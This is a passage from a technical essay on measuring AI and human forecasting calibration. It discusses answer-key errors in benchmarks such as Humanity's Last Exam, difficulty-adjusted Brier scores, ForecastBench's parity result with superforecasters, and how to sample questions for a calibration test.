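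The best strategy is to forecast the recorded outcome rather than the actual one. That suits someone competing for a prize, but it is bad for users. If a developer adjusts a model's confidence to fit labels with 5% errors, its confidence will be 94% when it should be 99%.

### Lopsided errors

Many label errors are systematic. Suppose an automated resolver searches the news and records "no" whenever it finds no report of an event. It rarely records a false "yes", but it misses some events that did happen. If it misses 10% of them, events with probability $p$ appear to happen with frequency $0.9p$. Events with a 90% chance appear to happen 81% of the time, and events with a 10% chance appear to happen 9% of the time. Calibrated forecasts therefore look too high across the whole range, and a forecaster who leans towards "no" gets an undeserved advantage. Random errors at a rate of 5% would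 instead raise the apparent frequency of the 10% events to 14%.

Wrong answer keys for factual questions also distort scores mostly in one direction. If the key is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, and an incorrect one usually gets none either, because it would have to match the mistake in the key. With 5% of keys wrong, a calibrated model therefore looks overconfident at every confidence level, by about 1 percentage point at 20% confidence and 5 points at 100%. The exception is a model that has learned the same false belief as the question writer, because it gets credit for the wrong answer.

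### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, used an AI agent and independent experts to audit 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

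The benchmark's maintainers confirm in their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), that they hadn't expected reviewers to verify every solution. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. The figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a question counts as disputed when even one expert disagrees. For the whole public set, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on an audit in which students at leading US universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions.

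The maintainers argue that a single reviewer can easily be wrong about such specialised questions. In several cases, one expert knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. Some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are fair reasons to prefer the 18% figure over the 30% one, but even the lower figure is a problem for calibration. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right and always certain would score about 85% accuracy and look overconfident by 15 points.

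The filter described earlier makes such errors more common because it kept questions that leading models got wrong. If only 2% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys, nearly all of those 1,400 questions would have passed the filter and made up 11% of the 13,000 questions sent to human review. Scale AI later offered a bounty for reports of serious errors.

*HLE-Verified*, from Alibaba, is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. Its reviewers accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. About half of the questions that failed the first check had valid answers, and many of the faults were in the formatting or the worked solution, so fewer than three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

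One of the wrong answers in the key concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the second model should accept a token if both are the same model. The correct answer is 100%, but the key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that small differences in how computer chips do the arithmetic can change the probabilities. Those differences have nothing to do with the method.

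The corrections improved the models' apparent calibration. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% on the full set and from 63% to 28% on the revised questions. Across eight models, accuracy rose by an average of 30 to 40 points on questions that had a faulty statement or answer. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement therefore probably came from credit for answers that were marked wrong under the old key, rather than from lower confidence.

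The corrected set may make the models look better than they are, however. The reviewers compared each answer key with eight attempts by several leading models and flagged a question as suspicious when they found strong disagreement. This check is less likely to catch a wrong key that matches the models' answers. The reviewers corrected questions only in subjects where they could check answers objectively, such as mathematics and chemistry. Dropping the 689 uncertain questions therefore changes the mix of subjects by removing a large share of the engineering and humanities questions.

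Other difficult benchmarks have similar flaws. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a research-level mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The hardest problems in the benchmark can take a specialist several days, so few people can check the answers.

### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

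Checking every question by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' results to decide which questions experts should look at first. They start from the common practice of summarising a model's ability in a single average score. If that summary is adequate, the chance that model $i$ gets question $j$ right follows the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

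$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty and $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the error rate. Stronger models are more likely to answer each question correctly, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the question may be flawed.

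Truong and colleagues calculated how strongly each question's results correlated with those of the other questions, and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had faults. The method is designed to pick out the worst questions, so 84% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark.

The faults included ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading mistakes. A Thai exam question asked how many nouns were in a passage, but the software that converted the page image to text had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking three, which removed the correct option. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the automatic grader accepted "\$7" but not "\$7.00".

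Grading mistakes can be far more common than errors in the key. Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had faults, and 28 of those were grading mistakes. A model that answers "\$7.00" with 99% confidence would look overconfident if the grader marked the answer wrong for its formatting. Faults can also distort rankings. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K after an earlier revision of the benchmark.

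Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes. The method can miss a faulty question if it affects strong and weak models equally, and it may flag a sound question because it tests an unusual skill. Dropping flagged questions without an expert check would remove many that strong models got wrong, making those models look better calibrated than they are.

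### Wrong and disputed resolutions

Forecasters answer questions before an answer key exists, so someone has to establish later what happened. In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He wore a dark jacket to a NATO summit in June. Everyone could see the jacket, but the question's wording didn't settle whether it counted as a suit, and a long argument followed. The market resolved "no".

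Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly had mistaken or controversial resolutions. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% from their earlier work, which used a language model with web search to resolve the questions.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes in more detail what goes wrong. Its system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

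An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The system had made four errors on these questions: one false "yes", one false "no", and two answers to questions it should have annulled (cancelled without scoring). The study's estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

It also estimates that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The lower rate is encouraging, but the interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. The automated questions also closed within about three months, which left less time for unforeseen events to undermine them.

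The full system annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 should have been annulled. The agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

The Gemini agents also sometimes took a lack of news as proof that nothing had happened. That is reasonable for an American attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about, but additions to the US Treasury's sanctions list may get little press coverage. One question was whether the Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to that list, and the agents got the answer wrong because they relied on search results instead of searching the sanctions database.

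If the resolver often missed events that happened, calibrated forecasts would look too high. The forecasting models in the study did give "yes" an average probability of 37% to 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved "yes". But to reduce 37% to 29%, the resolver would have to miss about a fifth of the events that happened. The hand check found one miss in a sample with roughly 30 such events, so missed events are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The models may have given too much weight to official plans. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no".

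### Writing questions that somebody can settle

Forecasters and decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check a question's wording in advance. The wording is too vague if someone who could see the future perfectly, but couldn't ask what the question means, would be unable to settle it. The suit question fails because she would see the jacket and still not know the answer.

This kind of drafting is difficult for AI systems. In trials at Good Judgment, they wrote questions that relied on data nobody collects and gave ambiguous resolution rules. The automated system above got better results by keeping only about one in nine of the 14,073 questions it generated, after other AI agents had checked them for clarity and quality and removed duplicates. Even so, expert forecasters who reviewed 149 of its questions rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

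Take the question "Will the United States have a serious measles outbreak in 2027?" A clairvoyant wouldn't know what counts as serious. "Will there be at least 2,000 measles cases?" is better, but it doesn't say whether suspected cases count or whose figures to use. Naming the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as the source solves that, but the CDC may publish December's cases in January and revise them later. A version that deals with these problems might be:

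> Will the CDC report at least 2,000 confirmed US measles cases for 2027? Organisers will use the national total on the CDC's measles page at 12:00 UTC on 31 January 2028 and ignore later revisions. If the page shows no total for 2027 at that time, they will add up the confirmed 2027 cases that state health departments have reported by 29 February 2028. If fewer than 45 states have reported a total by then, organisers will annul the question.

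The fallback source matters because all three questions that needed annulling in the hand check had missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources allowed for the other two didn't publish the necessary figures.

Precise wording also changes what people are forecasting. The final version is about the number of measles cases published on a web page, which can differ from the number of people who catch measles. Someone who expects many cases to go unreported should therefore give it a lower probability. A hospital planning for an outbreak needs to know about actual infections, so good calibration on the published count may not be enough.

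### Annulling questions after the event

Annulling questions selects on the outcome if some outcomes are more likely than others to lead to annulment, even though nobody gains or loses points on an annulled question.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 900 happen. People who bet on the favourite complain about the 100 that didn't, and the organisers annul 25 of those questions as ambiguous. Nobody complains about the other 900 questions, although their wording is just as ambiguous. Of the 975 questions left, 92.3% resolved "yes". The forecaster now looks underconfident by about 2 percentage points, and her Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.072. A rival who gave every event a 92% chance was overconfident, but now looks almost perfectly calibrated.

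Annulment can also depend on how easy an outcome is to prove. A news report can confirm that an event happened, but confirming that it didn't happen is harder. Suppose 1,000 events are each correctly given a 30% chance, and 300 happen. If the organisers annul 10% of the other 700 questions because they can't rule the event out, 32.3% of the remaining questions resolve "yes", and the forecasts look too low. Recording "no" whenever there is no report avoids this, but it makes forecasts look too high if the resolver misses real events.

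Organisers can reduce the problem by writing the rules for annulment in advance and giving the decision to someone who can't see the forecasts. They should also scrutinise expected outcomes as closely as surprising ones. Even a rule fixed in advance can remove questions based on their outcomes. For example, annulling every question with missing data would remove those about companies that went bankrupt and stopped publishing figures.

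Scoring the disputed questions both ways shows how much they affect the overall score. If 4 questions out of 100 are in dispute and a forecaster gave each a 90% chance, their resolution could change her overall Brier score by up to 0.032. That is more than the ForecastBench gap of 0.02 described earlier.

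## How to compare forecasters who answered different questions

When everyone answers the same questions, a surprising outcome or a wrong answer key affects all the scores, but the ranking can still be informative. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football prediction tournament at the University of York where everyone submits probabilities for each match.

Participants in online tournaments choose which questions to answer, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that they could get a better Brier score just by picking easy ones. Timing also affects difficulty, since it is harder to predict rain for next week than for tomorrow. AI companies release models at different times, and a model from 2026 can't make a genuine forecast about 2024, so any comparison with people who made their forecasts in 2024 has to allow for the different questions.

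### Subtracting the question effect

The usual method treats each score as the sum of three parts:

$$s_{fi} = \alpha_f + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{fi}$$

Here $s_{fi}$ is forecaster $f$'s Brier score on question $i$. The forecaster effect $\alpha_f$ is lower for better forecasters, the question effect $\gamma_i$ is higher for harder questions, and $\varepsilon_{fi}$ is noise. Analysts estimate the question effects from all forecasters' scores and subtract them from the scores.

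Suppose X answers only an easy question and scores 0.04, while Y answers only a hard one and scores 0.20, where lower scores are better. Z answers both, scoring 0.05 on the easy question and 0.25 on the hard one. X beats Z by 0.01 and Y beats Z by 0.05, so Y ranks ahead of X after adjusting for question difficulty, even though X's raw score is much better.

To make the result look like an ordinary Brier score, analysts can add the average question effect back. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that ForecastBench uses:

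$$\text{adjusted Brier}_i = \text{BS}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

If Z's scores serve as the question effects, their average $\bar\gamma$ is 0.15.

| Forecaster | Easy question | Hard question | Raw average | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | – | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Y | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In practice this takes many questions, because the noise in a single score can easily be larger than these differences.

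Analysts calculate the question effect after the outcome is known, so it includes luck, unlike "difficulty" as earlier sections used the word. Subtracting the question effect removes the bad luck that everyone shared.

The method assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Suppose Z is a weak forecaster who struggles with hard questions, and that a hard question adds only 0.12, not 0.20, to the scores of good forecasters like X and Y. X would then have scored 0.16 on the hard question, better than Y's 0.20, so the adjustment wrongly ranks Y ahead of X.

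The comparison also needs a forecaster like Z to link the two sets of questions. Without one, it has to go through a chain of other forecasters, and each link adds error. If four independent links each have a standard error of 0.01, the final difference has a standard error of 0.02.

A language model can be a misleading link between question sets because its knowledge goes out of date. If a model's Brier score worsens by 0.02 over two years for that reason alone, the adjustment will overestimate the later questions' difficulty by 0.02 and give everyone who answered them too much credit. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

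### Peer scores

A simpler approach is to compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11, each from a different person. Those forecasts are usually recent, so the comparison also accounts for questions getting easier as their deadlines approach.

Peer scores depend on who the peers are. Somebody who beats a group of beginners by 0.03 may be a worse forecaster than somebody who loses to a group of professionals by 0.01. The three-part model handles this better because it also estimates the peers' ability.

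Some versions, such as the one in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, also divide by the standard deviation of the scores on each question. This stops a few questions with widely spread scores from dominating the average, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose most people give an event roughly a 10% chance. If it doesn't happen, their scores are close to 0.01. If it does, their scores are around 0.81 and about nine times as spread out, so after the division an error counts only about a ninth as much as it would if the event hadn't happened. By the weighting rule that Lerch and colleagues describe, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would do best by stating about 1%.

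### Item response theory

Item response theory, originally a way to compare school students, estimates ability and difficulty together. The Rasch model from the previous section is its simplest form. More elaborate versions also let questions differ in how much they reveal about ability. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapt the theory to forecasts. In simplified form, their model is

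$$y_{fi} = b_i(t) + \lambda_i\theta_f + e_{fi}$$

where $y_{fi}$ is the probability that forecaster $f$ gave to what actually happened, transformed so that it can take any value. The question's easiness $b_i(t)$ changes with the time left until the deadline, $\theta_f$ is the forecaster's ability and $e_{fi}$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how much ability helps on that question. If it is zero, the question does nothing to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

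Merkle and colleagues applied the model to forecasts that the winning team in a US intelligence tournament collected between September 2011 and April 2013. The model assumes that a missing forecast carries no information about how well the person would have done, which they thought was unlikely to hold for all 1,593 participants on that team. They therefore analyzed only the 241 who had answered nearly all of 133 questions with two possible outcomes. Because these people had answered almost the same questions, the model was tested where it is least needed. Like the other methods, it will overrate people who answer only the questions they know something about.

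The model also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. On the transformed scale, 60% becomes 0.25 and 99% becomes 2.33, with the sign reversed if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 60% can expect an average of 0.05 if she states 60% and 0.47 if she states 99%. If the loading is the same whichever way the question resolves, exaggerating raises her estimated ability. *An IRT forecasting model* instead links item response theory to proper scoring rules.

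For language models, the usual data are right and wrong answers. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to answers from 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. It predicted held-out answers with an average AUROC of 0.83, and letting questions differ in how well they distinguish stronger models from weaker ones didn't improve this. The paper also trained a system to estimate a question's difficulty from its text, so that a new question doesn't need answers from many models first. This could help hospitals that want to compare models but can't share patient data. But the Rasch model uses only whether each answer was right, so it doesn't measure calibration.

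### Skill against a market price

When a question has a prediction market, its price can serve as the standard. The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's:

$$(p - y)^2 - (m - y)^2$$

Here $m$ is the market price, and a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the market gives an event 80% and a forecaster gives it 90%. Her result is −0.03 if the event happens and 0.17 if it doesn't. If 80% was the right probability, her result is 0.01 on average.

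This method needs no chain of forecasters, since everyone is compared with the market. However, it assumes markets are equally good on all questions, and a price set by a handful of amateurs is easier to beat than one with millions of dollars behind it.

Subtracting the market's score also doesn't identify who copied the market. A forecaster who copied the price gets the same score as one who arrived at the same number independently. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves that if everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction changes all the averages by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

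### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench combines two of these methods. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. The dataset questions come from templates. Bastani and colleagues give the example of whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The market questions come from four forecasting sites and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

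The original ranking used raw Brier scores. Karger and colleagues required every model to answer every question and filled in missing forecasts with 50% for dataset questions and the crowd's forecast for market questions. This comparison was fair while everyone had the same questions. But the superforecasters took part only in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had no questions in common with them.

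The institute now estimates the effect of each dataset question from all the forecasters' scores, as in the three-part model. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus notes that this method applies to the tournament leaderboard, where entrants can use any tools. A separate baseline leaderboard, for models without tools or market prices, uses the three-part model for both kinds of question.

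The overall score gives equal weight to two groups of questions, market and dataset. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. Dominus reports these rank correlations between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

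| Method | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulations included question sets in which different questions were hard for the forecasters than for the market. The simulations are good evidence that adjusting is better than not adjusting, but they can't show how large the errors are for real forecasters, because nobody knows their true ranking.

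### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute replaced the adjusted Brier score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \bigl(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\bigr)$$

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. At the time, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6, while the best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but scores only 51.

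On a single question, the index is 100 minus the gap between forecast and outcome in percentage points. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if she forecasts 70% and 70 if she forecasts 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. The index is therefore not strictly proper. The first version of the announcement said it was, and an addendum of 5 March corrected the mistake.

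The problem nearly disappears with many independent questions, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Over hundreds of questions, the average varies little by chance, so the forecasts that give the best expected Brier score also give almost the best expected index. In the institute's example with a true probability of 70%, ten independent questions were enough to bring the best strategy close to forecasting 70%. On any given day, the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score would.

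Comparisons over time are less reliable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. Good Judgment quoted the 80.3 in April, which confirms the starting point. The superforecasters' Brier score relative to the market stayed at −0.0173. Dominus traced the fall to the average question effect, which the institute adds back to that relative score before taking the square root. This average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved.

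This change also hid AI progress. The best AI system's index on market questions rose only slightly, from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. With the two averages removed, the best AI score relative to the market went from about +0.002 to −0.022, an improvement of 0.024 in Brier score. That is larger than the gap Bastani and colleagues reported between superforecasters and GPT-4.5.

Even the forecast of when AI would catch up depended on the scale. Extending a straight line through past adjusted Brier scores gave a parity date of March 2027, and doing the same with the index gave May 2027.

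### The parity result of July 2026

Parity came sooner than either line predicted. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Assuming equal accuracy between each system and the superforecasters, the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

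None of these p-values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. The institute also cautions that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with people from 2024 "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time".

Similarly, Wilson found no significant difference between professionals and bots in the 2026 FutureEval tournaments, where both answered the same questions and no adjustment was necessary.

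### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared later that month. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of AI. It objects that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment's clients get forecasts from teams who discuss each question and revise their answers.

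ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of individual superforecasters, so its result doesn't cover teams, which might do better. The age of the forecasts matters less, because both groups were predicting events that were still in the future, the superforecasters in 2024 and the AI systems in 2026. A perfect difficulty adjustment would make the dates irrelevant, but ForecastBench's adjustment assumes that markets were equally accurate in both years. If market prices became more accurate after 2024, beating them by 0.017 was easier in 2024 than in 2026.

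Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench's tournament questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters could also see the prices, and some mentioned using them.

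*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, from Vaticinus Research, tries to measure what forecasters contribute beyond the price. Its authors, who develop forecasting systems, fit one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the forecast, then measure how much the forecast improves the fit. Across 25 rounds, leading language models improved the fit by about 0.001 per question on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by 0.1%. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, or 9%.

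This supports Good Judgment's suspicion about ordinary language models, though the human figure comes from only 23 people in a single round. Specialised systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but the evidence for that was fragile.

In November, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with Polymarket prices on the same 16 questions, so no adjustment for difficulty was necessary. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democrat wins the undecided Alaska race. If a Republican wins, the scores will be 0.108 and 0.130. The races aren't independent, however. About three-quarters of the 0.015 gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were more confident than the market in Democrats who then won, and a good national election for Democrats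 could explain all three wins.

A new round of superforecasts would settle more. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by late November. Alexander talked to people at the institute before publishing *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) on 19 November, and he still cites the July result when he writes that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

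### 527 entries against the market

The July result compares AI with people. In August, Dominus tested whether any of 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, could beat the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown.

For that number, however, ForecastBench scores forecasters against the price on the day the forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the one in their instructions. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A model that copied the price it was given would therefore be expected to score 0.0076 worse than the newer price, and with enough questions it would count among the 442. Dominus compared the 273 entries on the published leaderboard with the older price and found that 204 scored the same or worse, but did not test whether the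 differences were significant.

| Forecast | Brier score relative to the due-date price | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | – | 72.3 |
| Price shown to forecasters | +0.0076 | – | 70.9 |

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appear to beat the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. But in 527 tests, a few results will look significant by luck. Dominus counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would still appear to beat it.

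A standard correction for this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. To keep false discoveries to about 5%, it requires the $k$-th lowest to be at most $0.05 \times k/527$. The lowest would have to be under 0.0001, unless many others were also very low. A p-value of 0.004 would count only if more than 40 entries had one that low. After this correction, no entry demonstrably beats the market.

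Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, because the institute chose them as its human benchmark in 2024, before there were any results. It is less convincing for Cassi's system. The institute named it in July because it topped the leaderboard, and the August test reuses many of the same outcomes, so the test doesn't remove the luck that helped it get there. Its forecasts on questions that resolved after July would be a fairer test.

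### When harder questions give an advantage

Dominus also tested the assumption that difficulty affects everyone equally. For each increase of 0.10 in the market's Brier score, the average forecaster's score rose by only 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives forecasters an advantage of 0.033 on the harder questions.

Part of this pattern comes from luck, because the market's Brier score depends on the outcome. Suppose the market gives an event 90% and a more cautious forecaster gives it 80%. If the event happens, the question looks easy and her score is 0.03 worse than the market's. If it doesn't, the question looks hard and her score is 0.17 better, even though she had no information that wasn't already in the market price.

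Sorting questions by their market price avoids this, since the price is known before the outcome. Dominus found that forecasters still did better relative to the market when its price was close to 50% than when it was close to 0% or 100%. The difference between the most and least uncertain groups of questions was 0.035 for the average entry and 0.013 for the 90 strongest. An entrant whose questions were more uncertain would therefore get a better adjusted score for the same skill. The superforecasters happened to have a balanced mix of questions, and adjusting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006.

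### Simulated worlds

Researchers can remove the effect of luck completely if they know the true probability $q$ of each event. Subtracting $q(1-q)$ from the expected Brier score of a forecast $f$ leaves only the forecaster's error, $(f-q)^2$. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does this with computer simulations, including a city-building game and a strategy game. The researchers pause the simulation, ask 24 language models what will happen next, and run it forward 1,000 times to find out how often each event occurs.

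Knowing the true probabilities removes luck from the scores, but the scores still depend on the questions because one game can be harder to understand than another. On events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, 17 of the 24 models beat a base-rate forecast in the city game, but none did in the strategy game.

Every model overestimated the rare events in the city game. These events had a 1.5% chance on average, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. But Lee and colleagues selected these questions because their true probability was 5% or less, so regression to the mean would produce some overestimation even if the models' errors were random. Checking calibration requires grouping the questions by forecast rather than by true probability.

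### The reliability diagram stays as it was

Difficulty adjustment corrects a forecaster's average score but doesn't change their reliability diagram, which still compares the stated probabilities with how often the events in that question set happened.

Suppose a forecaster and the market both give 80% to every question in two sets. In the first set, 80% of the events happen. In the second, which somebody filtered for surprises, only 60% do. The forecaster and the market both get a Brier score of 0.16 on the first set and 0.28 on the second, so her adjusted score is zero on both, and the adjustment has removed the effect of the filter. Yet her reliability diagram still shows perfect calibration on the first set and 20 points of overconfidence on the second.

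Plotted on the same diagram, the market's forecasts would be off by the same 20 points. That could mean the questions are unusual or that the forecaster and the market are both overconfident, but her adjusted score would be zero in either case.

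## How to choose questions and report calibration

Adjusting for difficulty can't correct a reliability diagram, so anyone measuring calibration has to start with the right questions. Survey researchers face the same problem when they decide whom to interview, and much of their method also applies to choosing questions.

### A sampling plan

Take a hospital that wants to know whether it can rely on a model's stated confidence when its pharmacists ask about drug interactions.

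The hospital first defines the target population as every question its pharmacists will ask the model over the next year. "Medical questions" would be too vague, because it would be unclear whether an exam question about anatomy belonged.

The hospital then needs a list of questions to draw from. Next year's questions don't exist yet, so it might use the 40,000 that pharmacists logged last year. The test can't include questions missing from the log, so the hospital should note any gaps it knows about, such as questions about drugs approved since then.

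Next, the hospital has to set rules for leaving out questions, such as duplicates, before it sees how any model answers. For forecasts, organisers also have to set the closing date and choose the source that will settle the question before anyone knows the outcome. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a platform that worked this way. Its research team added about one question a week, for example on how many US states would have high flu activity, and named an authoritative source for each in advance.

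The hospital then draws questions at random within groups. In a simple random draw of 1,000, a dangerous kind of question that makes up 1% of the log would appear only about ten times. If the hospital instead splits the log into five groups, one of them for that kind of question, and draws 200 from each, it gets about 200 of them. The groups have to be based on something known before the model answers, such as the subject.

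Finally, it scores every question drawn, including any the model refused or that were awkward to grade. If a grader swaps an awkward question for an easier one, the sample is no longer random. For forecasts, scoring begins only after all the deadlines have passed.

Finding the right answers takes the most time. The expert who checked automated resolutions in the study described earlier took 13 minutes per question. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take about 217 hours, whereas a public benchmark already includes the answers.

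### Reweighting to a target mix

A test with equal numbers from each group doesn't have the same mix as the population, but that is easy to correct. If $w_g$ is the share of the target population in group $g$, then

$$\text{overconfidence in the population} = \sum_g w_g \times \text{overconfidence in group } g$$

Suppose a model is overconfident by 10 points on hard questions and underconfident by 5 points on easy ones. On a test where 70% of questions are hard, it is overconfident by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points on average. If only 20% of questions in the target population are hard, its average overconfidence there is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points, which means it is underconfident by 2 points.

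Reweighting also changes the margin of error:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of test questions in the group and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation, within the group, of confidence minus correctness. Suppose $\sigma_g$ is 0.5 for hard questions and 0.3 for easy ones, and the test has 700 hard questions and 300 easy ones. The standard error of the −2 point estimate is then 1.4 points, so the true value could be zero. With 300 hard questions and 700 easy ones, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

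A population's ECE isn't the average of its groups' ECEs, so the analyst needs to reweight the questions and recalculate confidence and accuracy in every bin. Each question's weight is its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the test, which is 0.29 for the hard questions here and 2.67 for the easy ones. Unequal weights add noise, so these 1,000 questions give roughly the precision of 460 equally weighted ones, and the small-sample bias in ECE grows.

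### When reweighting fails

Reweighting corrects only the mix of groups. If the hard questions came from a benchmark that kept only questions that other models had answered wrong, the 10-point figure may be far too high, which would make the reweighted figure wrong too.

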